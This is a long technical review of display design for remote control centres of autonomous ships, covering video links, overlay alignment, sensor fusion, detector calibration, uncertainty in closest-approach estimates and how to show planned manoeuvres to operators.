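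Ujkani, Hohnrath and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Maritime Navigation with Mixed Reality*, tested a remote pilotage system on a Baltic ferry, using 360° cameras with a picture 3,840 pixels wide. If those pixels cover the full circle, each one spans about 3 metres at one nautical mile. The undetected yacht in the earlier example, stopped 2 miles away, would be less than two pixels wide if it is 10 metres long. The professional pilots and navigators in the trial judged the picture too poor for operational use and were disappointed when they zoomed in. A separate camera with a 5° lens and a picture 1,920 pixels wide would show the yacht about 60 pixels wide, but someone would have to point it in the right direction.

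Software then stitches the pictures into a panorama by matching features where neighbouring views overlap. This works well for distant ships but badly for close objects, because neighbouring cameras view them from noticeably different angles. If the cameras are 2 metres apart and the software aligns their pictures at the horizon, a kayak 20 metres away shifts by nearly 6° between them. The kayak can appear twice or lose part of its hull at the seam. The designer should keep seams away from the bow and let the operator open each camera's original picture.

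An uncompressed high-definition video stream takes about 1.5 gigabits a second, far too much for most ships' links. Compression reduces this to a few megabits, mainly by sending a complete frame now and then and only the changes in between. It also discards fine detail, which may include a small boat in choppy water. Because the frames in between build on earlier ones, one lost packet can spoil the picture until the next complete frame arrives.

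*Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel, 2025) reports a harbour test in which researchers from the German Aerospace Center sent four camera streams from a vessel over two mobile networks. On one provider's 5G network, the mean delay was 63 to 86 milliseconds, depending on the camera, and 3 to 5 per cent of packets were lost. On another provider's older LTE network, the delay was 85 to 131 milliseconds and 15 to 24 per cent of packets were lost. The LTE connection failed when a second control station joined, and both signals weakened near cranes and dry docks.

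The classification society Bureau Veritas sets a guideline limit of 2.5 seconds for video delay. The LTE video was well within this limit on average but lost about a fifth of its data, so a link can meet the delay limit and still be poor. A centre's contract should also limit packet loss and the longest interruption, and should specify whether delay is measured from the lens to the screen or only across the network.

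### Flat screens, video walls, headsets and virtual bridges

In the crossing encounter, the target stays 45° to starboard of own ship's bow until the collision. A forward camera with a 60° view covers only 30° on each side, so an operator who watches that camera alone would never see the target.

A flat screen has to shrink a wide view to fit it in. The desktop version of the Baltic system fits up to 140° of the horizon on a 27-inch touchscreen. From 60 centimetres away, the screen fills only about 53° of the operator's view, so ships appear at well under half their natural size and may seem farther away than they are. The display should show the range of any selected ship as a number and offer a view at natural scale.

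A curved video wall can show a wide view at life size. The designers of NTNU's 225° cockpit went through seven rounds of prototypes, starting with a single screen in a van, and tested the workstation on the small ferry milliAmpere1. The Ocean Autonomy Cluster says the panoramic picture, directional sound and touch feedback substantially improved situation awareness, but gives no figures. The perspective is exactly right from only one seat, and a life-size view from one ship leaves little room for views from four others.

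With a headset, the operator can look in any direction but sees only part of the horizon at a time. Halldale's *A Caution on MR Headsets* gives reported fields of view of 90–95° for Apple's Vision Pro and 120° for the Varjo XR-4. Some headsets also show the room through their own cameras, so the wearer can still see the desk. According to *Passthrough Extended Reality in Maritime Commissioning* (2025), these headsets display more precise graphics over a wider field than transparent glasses, but with slight distortion and an uneven frame rate.

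Headsets can also give stereo depth, but Laera, Fiorentino and colleagues (2021) note in *Augmented reality for maritime navigation data visualisation* that the difference between the two eyes' views becomes less important beyond about 70 metres. Stereo could therefore help with mooring but not with judging the distance of a ship a mile away. It also needs stereo cameras. The Baltic system projected an ordinary 360° picture onto a sphere around the wearer, so the real ships in it had no stereo depth.

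A virtual bridge replaces video with a three-dimensional scene, which a computer draws from the chart, the ship's motion and its tracks. A hundred tracks of 50 bytes each, updated every second, need about 40 kilobits a second, roughly a hundredth of one video stream. The scene stays clear in fog, and the operator can view the ship from above. But a yacht missing from the tracks won't appear in the scene, and realistic open water may convince the operator that the area is clear more readily than an empty patch of chart would. Zhang and colleagues report that the lack of sensory feedback can already make remote control feel like a game. A computer-drawn sea could easily make this worse.

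| | Flat screens | Curved wall | Headset | Virtual bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of view | Wide only if shrunk | Wide at natural size | Any direction, about 90–120° at once | Any direction or viewpoint |
| Sense of distance | Weak; needs figures | Better, from one seat | Stereo at close range, with suitable cameras | Depends on the display and the tracks |
| Shared viewing | Easy | Easy, with some distortion | One headset per person | Easy on a screen |
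| Bandwidth | Selected cameras only | All cameras in view | Usually the whole panorama | Very low |
| Fatigue | Familiar office work | A large moving picture may cause nausea | Eye strain | Depends on the display |

Flat screens are the sensible default for an operator with several ships. A video wall makes more sense for someone who steers one ship directly, and a headset makes more sense for short jobs at close range. A virtual bridge is a useful fallback when the link to the ship cannot carry video, provided it is drawn so that operators cannot mistake it for a camera picture.

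### Lining up a label with a ship

To label a ship in the video, the software first calculates the ship's bearing from the two vessels' positions. It then subtracts own ship's heading and the camera's direction relative to the bow. The result is θ, the angle between the ship and the centre of the picture. On a level ship with an ordinary lens, the label belongs *x* pixels to the right of centre:

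$$x = \frac{W}{2}\cdot\frac{\tan\theta}{\tan(\varphi/2)}$$

Here *W* is the width of the picture in pixels and φ is the camera's horizontal field of view. Suppose a camera points 30° to starboard and has a 60° field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide. The crossing target is 15° right of the camera's centre line, so its label belongs 446 pixels right of the picture's centre. Real lenses distort the picture slightly, so an installer has to measure the distortion as well as the direction the camera actually points.

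The label's height in the picture depends on the ship's motion. From a camera 20 metres up, the waterline of a ship one mile away is only 0.6° below the horizontal. If the measured pitch is wrong by 1°, a mark meant for that waterline appears either on water about 700 metres away or above the horizon, depending on the direction of the error. Pitch mainly moves objects ahead up and down in the picture, and roll mainly moves those on the beam. An uncorrected 5° roll moves the crossing target at 45° up or down by about 3.5°.

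Sideways errors are more dangerous because they can put the label on another ship. The table shows how far several errors move it.

| Source of error | At 200 metres | At 1 nautical mile | At 4 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading or camera direction wrong by 1° | 3.5 m | 32 m | 129 m |
| Position wrong by 10 metres across the line of sight | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Label 2 seconds out of step with the video, target crossing the view at 12 knots | 12 m | 12 m | 12 m |
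| Label 2 seconds out of step, own ship turning at 30° a minute | 3.5 m | 32 m | 129 m |

Position errors therefore matter most beside a quay, and heading errors in open water.

A label is closer to the wrong ship once its error exceeds half the gap between two ships in the picture. With a 1° error, this can happen to any two ships less than 2° apart, which is about 65 metres at one mile. The ships may actually be far apart, since a boat half a mile away and a cargo ship 4 miles away can lie on almost the same bearing.

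Suppose a cargo ship and a boat engaged in fishing approach own ship from its port side, a mile away and 50 metres apart across the line of sight. The fishing boat has no AIS. A 32-metre error can move the cargo ship's label onto the fishing boat. The operator may then conclude that own ship can hold its course, when it must keep clear of the fishing boat. Software that snaps each label to the nearest object in the picture would hide small errors, but here it would attach the label to the wrong vessel.

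Delay causes a mismatch only when the label and the video differ in age. If both are two seconds old, they still match, although own ship has moved 12 metres at 12 knots. If the software draws a current label on two-second-old video, the crossing target's label is still in the right place while both ships hold their courses, because the bearing doesn't change. Once own ship is turning at 30° a minute, the label is off by 1°, or about 110 metres at the 3.4-mile range where the planned turn begins. The error therefore appears when the operator wants to check that the turn is working.

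Timing must be more precise when the ship rolls. A ship that rolls 5° each way every ten seconds reaches about 3° a second, so a mismatch of a tenth of a second makes labels bob visibly. Storing the heading, roll and pitch with each frame lets the software draw the labels for the moment of capture. The software must also adjust the AIS positions to that moment, because a large ship on a steady course at 12 knots normally transmits its position only every ten seconds and travels 62 metres in that time.

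Procee and colleagues point out that a label in the right place confirms that both ships' positioning systems and own ship's heading sensor are working, while a misplaced label reveals a fault. They worry, however, that looking for the cause could distract the navigator from a collision risk. The designer can shorten that search by drawing the horizon and labelling a charted lighthouse whenever one is in view. If the drawn horizon is tilted against the real one, the roll or pitch is wrong. If the lighthouse's label is to one side of it, the likely cause is the heading or the camera's direction.

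### What the trials tested

Laera and colleagues found only 11 augmented reality designs for ship navigation in papers available by April 2020. Most used ordinary monitors, partly because several people can share one. The designs showed between one and 12 items at once, with a median of about five, and they suggest this may be the best number. The evidence is weak, because the median reflects what designers chose to draw, and nobody compared five items with three or ten.

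The review counts two designs tested in augmented reality and two in virtual reality. One of the 11 designs was for operators of crewless vessels. In its test, 12 people with pleasure-craft training watched recorded video with a compass, heading and obstacles drawn on it, while researchers assessed their situation awareness and workload. Because the video was recorded, the experiment could not show whether the graphics improved control of a ship. *A review of augmented reality applications for ship bridges* concluded that such systems needed much more work before they would suit commercial use.

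Procee and colleagues proposed a headset display that would show a red box around a dangerous target, a red fence around water to avoid and green "runway" lights along a suggested route. These concepts were untested.

Nordby's group in Oslo has focused on making AR graphics consistent. In *A User Interface Design Framework for Augmented-Reality-Supported Maritime Navigation*, Nordby, Fauske and colleagues (2024) argue that AR can reduce "head-down time", when a navigator looks at instruments instead of out of the window, and that it also suits video in ROCs. The first benefit does not carry over directly, because an operator ashore looks at screens anyway, but AR could still reduce how often the operator looks back and forth between the video and the chart. According to the Research Council of Norway, the group's OpenAR project aimed to add AR components to OpenBridge, and its partners included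 Kongsberg Maritime and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. Nordby also worked on van den Oever, Fjeld and colleagues' *A Field Study of Multi-User Augmented Reality to Facilitate Collaborative Ship Navigation*, which addresses the problem that a headset normally serves one person.

The Baltic trial compared displays most directly. Three men aged 45 to 65 carried out 42 tests with a desktop screen, a virtual reality headset and transparent AR glasses. They highlighted ships, placed markers, set a bearing line and acted out harbour arrivals and departures. They then rated usability, their own situation awareness and any sickness. The average usability score was 68 out of 100, around the threshold for "good". The three displays scored similarly, and the participants disagreed about which was best.

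Some wearers of the virtual reality headset reported mild eye strain after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. The "shore" equipment was aboard the same ferry, connected by Wi-Fi, so the wearers stood on a moving deck, which may have made them feel worse. The Wi-Fi connection also avoided the delays and losses of a real ship-to-shore link. Ujkani and colleagues conclude that all three displays are suitable in principle, but the trial gives no reason to buy headsets for a whole centre.

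Gregor's (2023) study is a better model for longer watches. Each of its 39 participants monitored a simulated container ship in the Arctic at three levels of immersion and answered questions three times per run, so Gregor could track changes in situation awareness, trust and motion sickness over time.

In *SubSense* (2025), eight participants used an underwater vehicle to move delicate objects between fixed positions, following the rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They did the task once with ordinary video and once with a headset and touch feedback, while the researchers measured the time taken and the damage done. The study reports better awareness with the headset, but the display and the touch feedback changed together, so it is unclear which helped.

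*EgoExo++* (2024) adds a computer-generated outside view of the vehicle, which could also help an operator bring a ship alongside a quay. Fifteen participants gave it a usability score of 77.5, above the usual midpoint of 68. In a separate simulated mission, each operator used the ordinary camera view before the new one, so any improvement may be partly due to practice.

The Apple Vision Pro trial was a demonstration by the drone maker Blueye Robotics, whose *Underwater ROV operations in mixed reality with Apple Vision Pro* (2024) gives its first impressions of controlling its X3 vehicle with the headset. In March 2026 the company described a "virtual control center" that displays live video beside sonar on Samsung's Galaxy XR, a headset that costs $1,799, about half as much as Apple's. These demonstrations show that the equipment works together, but not that pilots miss less or work faster.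 Underwater pilots also handle objects a few metres away, where depth perception matters much more than it does to a ship's lookout.

### Clutter, unlabelled boats and frozen video

In the Baltic trial, participants who wore the AR glasses complained that the labels blocked their view when several ships lay on the same bearing. The prototype already hid each ship's details behind a button and let the wearer switch off whole layers. Participants found it useful to switch information off, but the trial did not compare cluttered and uncluttered versions.

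On a flat screen, the designer could put short labels in a strip above the horizon, join them to their ships with thin lines and show full details only for the selected ship. *Maritime head-up display (mHUD)* describes a ring of LEDs, 2 metres across, that shows the direction of traffic, buoys and shallow water without putting graphics on the picture. Twelve navigation students tried it in a bridge simulator, so it is unclear how well it would work beside several video screens ashore.

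Even a tidy overlay can draw attention away from objects without labels. In the crossing encounter, the target has a bright box around it, while the yacht that the detector missed, dead ahead on the planned course, is a few grey pixels with no box. Adding the detector's confidence to the labels wouldn't help, because the yacht has no label. One remedy is to show the water ahead on the planned new course without graphics for a few seconds before the turn, preferably through a zoomed camera. This takes time, so it suits the open-water encounter better than the fjord. Laera and colleagues describe no test of this remedy among their 11 designs. An experimenter could test it by placing an unlabelled boat in some runs and comparing how often operators find the boat with and without the overlay.

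Frozen video is harder to notice at sea than on a road, because a calm sea with a distant ship may look almost the same 30 seconds later, even though own ship travels 185 metres in that time at 12 knots. The labels may keep moving because their data arrives separately, which makes the frozen video look live. A spinning "live" symbol generated ashore would also keep moving after the video froze.

The display should calculate the video's age from a time stamp that the camera adds to each frame at capture. It could put a thick border around the picture after one second without a new frame and remove the labels after two. The software should also compare successive frames, because a faulty camera can send the same picture repeatedly with new time stamps. Frames from a working camera always differ slightly, even in a flat calm. Bokern and colleagues measured delay and packet loss, but not whether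 an operator noticed a frozen picture. A simulator trial could measure this by freezing the video halfway through a crossing encounter and timing the operator's response with and without the border.

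## Showing what the sensors detect and how certain they are

A box around a ship in the video means the software has detected something there. The box alone doesn't show which sensors contributed to it, how accurate the position is, or how often such boxes contain only a wave. The operator needs to know this before the software turns the ship because of one target's estimated course.

### From separate sensors to one track

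*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the sensors that ships carry, including lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

| Sensor | What it supplies | Resolution | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-band radar | Range and bearing, including of small objects | 1–15 m in range, 0.5–1° in bearing | Waves, rain, snow |
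| S-band radar | Range and bearing; works better in bad weather | 10–30 m in range, 1–2.3° in bearing | Waves, rain, other radars |
| AIS | Identity, position, course and speed | About 10 m | Transmitters switched off, false signals |
| Visible-light camera | Appearance and bearing | Fine, but no direct range | Darkness, haze, rain, glare |
| Thermal camera | Heat image, day or night | Coarser than visible light | Hot backgrounds, heavy rain |
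| Lidar | Three-dimensional shape at short range | About 2 cm in range | Rain, snow, haze, reflections off the water |

Sensor fusion combines these measurements into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position and movement. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, describe a system that fuses radar, AIS and camera data aboard a ship. They tested it on 135 minutes of recordings from the waters around Zhoushan in China. It works in three steps:

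1. The software compares the position, speed and course of every AIS report with those of every radar target. It divides each difference by the error it expects, rejects pairs that differ too much, and chooses the one-to-one matches with the smallest total difference.
2. It averages each matched pair, giving more weight to the sensor with the smaller expected error. Radar positions get worse with distance, so a distant track depends mostly on AIS.
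3. It detects ships in the video and matches them to the tracks. A ship's horizontal place in the picture gives its bearing, and its height in the picture gives a rough distance.

Each step can introduce errors. About 83 per cent of the AIS and radar pairs the software matched were correct, and it found 80 per cent of the true pairs. It matched 96.5 per cent of ships in the video to the right track in open water, but only 74.9 per cent in a narrow channel, where ships often lay on nearly the same bearing. A wrong match labels one ship with another's name and course, much as a misaligned overlay does.

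Fusion can also hide the loss of a sensor. When Liu and colleagues simulated a lost AIS signal, a track that switched directly to radar jumped 210 metres. Their smoothing method reduced the jump to 23 metres. The smoother track is more accurate and easier to plan with, but the jump at least let the operator see that something had changed. A display that smooths its tracks should therefore show which sensors each track currently relies on.

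### Four doubts about a track

The operator may be unsure whether an object is there, what it is, where it is or where it is going. A single "confidence" figure can't cover all four, because it may be certain that a radar echo is a ship but uncertain what course the ship is on.

| Doubt | Usual display | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is it there? | Existence score, or a faint symbol for a weak track | Anything below the threshold disappears |
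| What is it? | Class label, often with a score | Hides the second most likely answer |
| Where is it? | Ellipse around the position | Looks like a hard boundary |
| Where is it going? | Fan of predicted paths | Usually leaves out deliberate turns |

The existence score estimates the probability that a track follows a real object. It rises when a sensor detects the object again and falls when a sensor misses it, so it can fall wrongly when the object is somewhere the sensor cannot detect it. Larsen and Mathiassen (2026), in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, combined a radar with a lidar that was reliable only to 50 metres but updated about 12 times as often. For a vessel farther away, the software counted about 12 lidar misses between radar sweeps. It assumed a 40 per cent chance of detection everywhere, so each miss multiplied the track's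 weight by about 0.6, and 12 misses left 0.2 per cent of it. On a common tracking measure with a maximum of 100, the two sensors together scored 42.0, while the radar alone scored 74.3. The combination scored 81.4 when the software accounted for how likely each sensor was to detect an object, or report a false one, in each place.

The threshold for reporting an object matters just as much. In *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System*, Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues (2025) tracked traffic on the Trondheim Fjord with a shore radar. With a high threshold, a conventional tracker produced no false tracks, but it never found a 4.7-metre boat or a stationary fishing boat. With a low threshold, it found most of the traffic along with many short-lived false tracks. Their method, which also searches the raw radar data for weak targets, tracked the small boat about two minutes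 earlier than the low-threshold tracker and produced only two brief false tracks. Better processing therefore helps more than asking the operator to choose a threshold, though the display could still show weak tracks as faint symbols that don't raise an alarm.

Some detectors can't supply a useful class label. *WUTDet* (2026), a large collection of ship images for training detectors, puts every ship in a single class, on the grounds that small, distant ships lack enough detail and that ship type has limited importance for collision avoidance. The first reason is fair, but the second is wrong whenever a power-driven ship meets a vessel engaged in fishing. NavEYE's detector was trained on these images, so it can report "ship" but not what kind. Other classifiers do name a type, but *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that ordinary image classifiers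 give no usable measure of certainty. "Vessel, type unknown" is a better label than a guess, because it prompts the operator to zoom in.

The display should show the ellipse's confidence level beside it, because an operator could otherwise take the ellipse for the limit of where the ship can be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an ellipse drawn at one standard deviation contains the true position only 39 per cent of the time, so the ship is outside it more often than inside. An ellipse drawn at two standard deviations contains the true position 86 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent ellipse has to be about 2.4 times as long and wide as the first.

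The fan of predicted paths depends on the target's course, which radar works out from successive positions. At 12 knots the target moves 370 metres in a minute, so a sideways error of 32 metres over that distance puts the estimated course off by 5°. With a 5° error either way, the fan is more than 700 metres wide after 11 minutes, and in a busy harbour several such fans would cover the chart.

### Carrying the error through to the turn

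In the crossing encounter, own ship turns 30° to starboard at a range of 4 nautical miles and is predicted to pass 1.04 miles from the target. The company's limit is 1 mile, so the display shows the manoeuvre as safe. The predicted distance assumes that the target steers exactly west.

Let *e* be the difference between the target's actual course and due west, positive if it steers north of west. Both ships make 12 knots, so the CPA in nautical miles is

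$$\mathrm{CPA} = 4\sin\frac{30^\circ + e}{2}$$

If the target actually steers 275°, the CPA is 1.20 miles, but at 265° it is only 0.87 miles. An error of just over 1° in that direction is enough to bring the CPA below the one-mile limit. If 5° is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the chance of passing within a mile is about 42 per cent, although "CPA 1.04" appears to meet the limit.

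A course error of 5° is modest compared with the 9.9° average that Liu and colleagues found when they checked their fused tracks against a GPS logger aboard a ferry. They checked only one ferry, so the figure may not hold for other ships or radars. With a 9.9° error, the closest point of approach (CPA) could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.36 miles.

Knowing the spread in the estimate of the target's course changes how far own ship should turn. A turn of 34° keeps the ships a mile apart even if the estimate is off by 5° in the unfavourable direction, and is only a minor detour in open water. With a 9.9° error, the turn has to be about 39°. The software could instead wait for a better estimate, but waiting two and a half minutes would reduce the passing distance by as much as the 5° error could.

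The display should show the range for the closest point of approach (CPA) together with the limit, as in "CPA 0.87–1.20, limit 1.0", with the lower figure highlighted. A percentage is more compact but harder to check, and the operator would have to trust that the software has estimated its own errors correctly.

### Why a score of 0.9 may mean 75 per cent

Detection confidence is the score that a machine-learning detector attaches to each object it reports. Although it looks like a probability, it is one only after calibration, which means comparing the scores with what was really there and correcting them.

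Suppose a company checks 100 objects that its detector scored at 0.9 and finds that only 75 are real. An operator who reads 0.9 as a probability would expect 10 of them to be false, but 25 are. A calibrated display would show 0.75 for the same objects.

The expected calibration error, a standard measure of the problem, groups detections by score and finds the gap between each group's average score and its share of real objects. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the example the gap is 0.15. If the company also checks 300 objects scored at 0.6 and finds that 165 are real, the gap for that group is 0.05 and the overall error is 0.075. That is half the error in the high scores, on which the operator is most likely to rely, so a buyer should ask for the figures for each group.

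The same check works for position. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of detectors for cars, compares the share of objects that should lie within the predicted margins with the share that do. If a ship's 95 per cent ellipses contain only 70 per cent of the true positions, the ellipses are too small.

Calibration doesn't carry over reliably from one setting to another. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that one detector's calibration error grew towards the edge of the picture. Fog causes a more serious problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on two earlier driving studies to argue that a change of conditions hurts detectors mainly by making them miss objects. Recalibration can correct the scores of the objects they do report, but detection still gets worse. A company would need separate checks for day, night, rain and fog. Each check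 needs plenty of examples, because even if 75 objects in a sample of 100 reported objects are real, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 83 per cent.

### What maritime detectors achieve

Researchers seem not to have published a calibration error for a shipboard detector in 2025 or 2026. The nearest claim concerns drones that look for floating containers. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) describes their confidence scores as well calibrated and reports typical values of 0.93 to 0.96 with little variation. These values alone don't show calibration, which depends on how often the detections were correct. In a separate comparison of detectors, 99.8 per cent of the reported objects were real. If the same was true during the mission, the scores were slightly too low.

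Published detection results are more common, and they vary widely with the task. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which teams had to find buoys in camera images and match them to a chart. The winning entry found only 69 per cent of the buoys in the images, though 92 per cent of the buoys it reported were real. The runner-up found 76 per cent but made more false reports. In *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026), a detector trained on pictures of the marina it watches found 90 per cent of the vessels, and 95 per cent of its reports were correct. That result is more relevant to a ferry that always uses the same quays than to a ship on an unfamiliar coast.

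Speed matters too. The best thermal-camera entry in the MaCVi challenge scored 0.83 on a measure that combines false reports and misses, compared with 0.63 for the organisers' standard detector. But it combined six models and needed about 100 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. In the fjord version of the crossing encounter, it would finish processing only two images before the collision. The standard detector handled about 32 images a second.

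These results count misses in single images, but a ship's camera takes many images of the same object. A boat that is too small or too faint to detect in one frame is usually too small or faint in the next, so the extra images help less than they would if each gave an independent chance of detection. With an independent 69 per cent chance per image, a buoy would almost never be missed ten times in a row. Kiefer and colleagues name small objects as the central difficulty in the thermal challenge, where navigational marks were typically about 8 pixels wide and 19 high.

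### The object that has no score

Calibrating confidence scores does not help with a yacht that the system fails to detect. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a missed object has no confidence score to correct.

Ordinary detectors don't calculate the probability that an area of water is empty, which a designer would need to shade the water by that probability. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive it from the detectors' confidence scores. Recalibrating for areas of one size cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, but the error for areas of other sizes was about as bad as before. A "95 per cent clear" label on the planned course would therefore mean little unless the maker had built the detector to estimate that probability.

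Four more practical remedies are available.

| Remedy | When it would reveal the yacht | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show which targets the planner uses | The operator sees the yacht elsewhere and notices that it is missing | Little |
| Mark areas the sensors can't cover | Never directly, but it warns the operator if the yacht is in such an area | Must change with the weather |
| Flag disagreement between sensors | At least one sensor has detected the yacht | False flags |
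| Keep raw radar and video available | The yacht is visible and the operator looks | Attention and bandwidth |

The interface in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) lists what the ship has perceived about nearby vessels in a table beside the map. A table is good for checking a target the operator already has in mind, but it doesn't show that a vessel is missing. Operators could more easily notice a missing vessel if the display drew a symbol on the radar picture for every target the planner uses, because the vessel's radar echo would have no symbol.

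Coverage marks work well for fixed gaps, such as the 65° blind sector astern in Larsen and Mathiassen's radar trial, where a faster ship might be overtaking. But a ring at the radar's nominal range would mislead operators. The Trondheim radar reaches 13 kilometres, yet even the best method took about four minutes to track the 4.7-metre boat, which started 9 kilometres away and was heading towards the radar. A useful ring would show the distance at which the system normally finds a small boat in the current sea and weather.

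Flags that mark disagreement between AIS and radar could easily become a nuisance. NavEYE failed to match a fifth of the true AIS and radar pairs, so a display that flagged every unmatched report would wrongly flag about one ship in five. The system could also miss a real disagreement, because its settings appear to let two reports match when they are more than a kilometre apart, provided their speeds and courses agree. A false AIS position could then pull the track away from the real ship without warning. The flag therefore needs a tighter distance limit than the matching does. The designer could also restrict flags to objects near the planned course, where a flag is worth the interruption even if it proves false.

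Shortly before a turn, the display should show the raw radar picture around the new course beside the zoomed camera view, in case the detector and tracker have both discarded the yacht. The software's filters have to be off because they can remove more than intended. Herrmann and colleagues, for example, blank out strong stationary echoes to remove land, but this can also remove buoys.

A second detector of a different kind might find some of what the first misses. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) explores models that interpret images and text together, and uses anomaly alerts to send an operator to a remote-steering station. Five people, three of whom had never driven a boat, tried the arrangement. The trial was meant to improve the prototype, so it provides little evidence of how many hazards a second detector would catch.

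### Experiments with operators

Nobody seems to have tested whether remote operators make better decisions when a display shows a range of CPAs instead of one figure. The closest experiment comes from submarines. Kirschenbaum (2014) studied how the form of the display affects people's performance in locating another vessel by passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses and so can't fix the vessel's course, speed and range. Software can present this uncertainty as a table of possible solutions or as an area on a plot.

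A submarine crew's task closely resembles judging a target that only a camera has detected, because in both cases the operator has a good bearing but a poor range. It is less like supervising a fused radar and AIS track. The crew works on the problem continuously, however, whereas an ROC operator may have been watching another ship a minute earlier.

Two studies of ship control examined uncertainty but not ways to display it. In *Cognitive Demands of Collision Avoidance in Simulated Ship Control*, participants steered through 100 six-minute trials on a radar simulator. Their workload rose markedly when another vessel broke the rules, because they had to monitor it more closely and delay their own manoeuvre until its intentions were clear. A fan of paths based on measurement error wouldn't help much, since the doubt is about what the other navigator will decide. In *Nautical Collision Avoidance*,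 87 people recruited online steered a simulated ship past a cargo ship, which in one experiment sometimes turned unpredictably. Online participants can show how people trade safety against delay, but they don't reliably show how trained navigators read a CPA.

Research in other fields gives a reason for caution about fans. *Effect of Visualization Training on Uncertain Spatial Trajectory Predictions* notes that people who predict uncertain paths, such as a hurricane's, are often overconfident. In its first experiment, people's average estimates were more accurate with a linear visual aid. Ship operators are probably prone to the same overconfidence, because it concerns how people judge movement in general. A particular visual aid is less certain to help them, because navigators already have practice with vectors and closest approaches.

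There is more research on cars, but it addresses a different question. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf argue in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* that findings from self-driving cars can logically transfer to autonomous vessels, but their review concerns explanations, and most of its studies put people in or in front of a single simulated car. Measures of calibration transfer easily because they are calculated the same way for a pedestrian as for a yacht. Results about how people use the display transfer less well, because a driver has seconds to react and can usually stop within a short distance, while a ship's operator has minutes to react but needs much more room to stop.

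## Showing the manoeuvre the ship plans to make

An operator who has checked every track still cannot judge a planned turn unless the interface shows it. To stop a bad manoeuvre in time, the operator has to see the plan before the ship begins to turn, along with enough of the analysis behind it to spot a mistake.

### The minimum display

A plan display needs at least four items: the planned track on the chart, the next course and speed, when the manoeuvre begins, and whether the ship intends to give way or stand on. The simplest version of the mock radar screen by van de Merwe and colleagues shows most of them. In their example of a head-on encounter, the letters "GW", for give way, appear beside own ship, and its planned track extends ahead in three six-minute steps. An operator can see that the ship is about to turn 12° to starboard.

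Six-minute steps suit open water. In the crossing encounter, own ship plans to turn 30° to starboard in two minutes and will pass closest to the target, at 0.9 nautical miles, in nearly 12 minutes. An 18-minute track covers both the turn and the closest approach. In the fjord version, the collision is three and a half minutes away, so the whole encounter fits inside the first step and the track needs a mark about every 30 seconds.

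A planned track without times can be ambiguous. For example, if own ship's track crosses a target's track at a point that the target will reach in 7 minutes and own ship in 16, own ship will pass astern of the target. The two lines would cross in the same way on the chart if own ship were going to pass ahead or hit the target. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* draws the predicted movements of own ship and the targets as rows of dots, and own ship's dots are closer together where it moves more slowly. Labelling a few dots in each row with the time in minutes would let the operator quickly match the ships' positions at a given time.

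Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, found that operators can misread a planned route shown only as a line. Seven deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, played operators in charge of eight ships. When a ship raised an alert, the student went to a simulated bridge, saw the proposed route as a dotted line on the electronic chart, and had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The route passed astern of the first and then turned to port to gain distance from the second, but students thought the ship would turn to port and cross ahead of both. Five of the seven said plans were much harder to follow when they involved more than one other ship. Time marks might have prevented the misreading, but the experiment did not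 include them.

The display should also show the return to the original route. If own ship turns to 030° as planned but the software brings it back to north five minutes later, the passing distance falls from 0.9 to about 0.45 miles. The operator could not foresee this from a panel that shows only "next course 030°".

When the ship plans to hold its course, the display needs a label as well as a straight line on the chart. In a crossing encounter where the target approaches from port and own ship must stand on, the label should name the target and give the condition for acting, for example "Standing on for target 3; turns to starboard at 1.5 miles if target 3 has not turned". If the label reads "No conflict" while the video shows a ship on a steady bearing, the operator knows that something is wrong.

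Designers have not settled on a way to draw any of this. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, sketches yet another colour scheme.

| Design | Planned manoeuvre | Other tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues (2023) | Dotted red line | None |
| *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* | White dots | Alternative in orange, original route in faint red |
| Porathe | Solid green line | Dashed green if the COLREGs allow it, yellow or red if not |

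One design uses red for the plan, another for the original route and a third for a breach of the rules. Given IMO's rules on colour coding, it would be safer to show the plan as a solid line and alternatives as dashed lines, with a short text label, than to use any of these palettes.

### Why the layers begin with the decision

Van de Merwe and colleagues organise the information displayed beyond the minimum using a four-stage model of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. They treat the last stage as pure execution, which leaves three layers to display. The layers appear in the reverse of the order in which the software works, with the decision first, then the analysis, then the information from the sensors.

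| Layer | What it would add in the crossing encounter |
|---|---|
| Decision | "Give way"; 030° in two minutes; the planned track |
| Analysis | The target in red, marked as a crossing motor vessel; any other ship that affected the plan in orange; where own ship can manoeuvre in the next six minutes; the factors behind its safe speed |
| Inputs | An identifier and a first classification for every target; the status of each sensor |

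They reason that an operator first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all. If the plan looks right, the operator may need nothing more. If it looks odd, the analysis may show why, and an operator who needs all the information can also check the inputs. This saves time, which matters when the turn is two minutes away.

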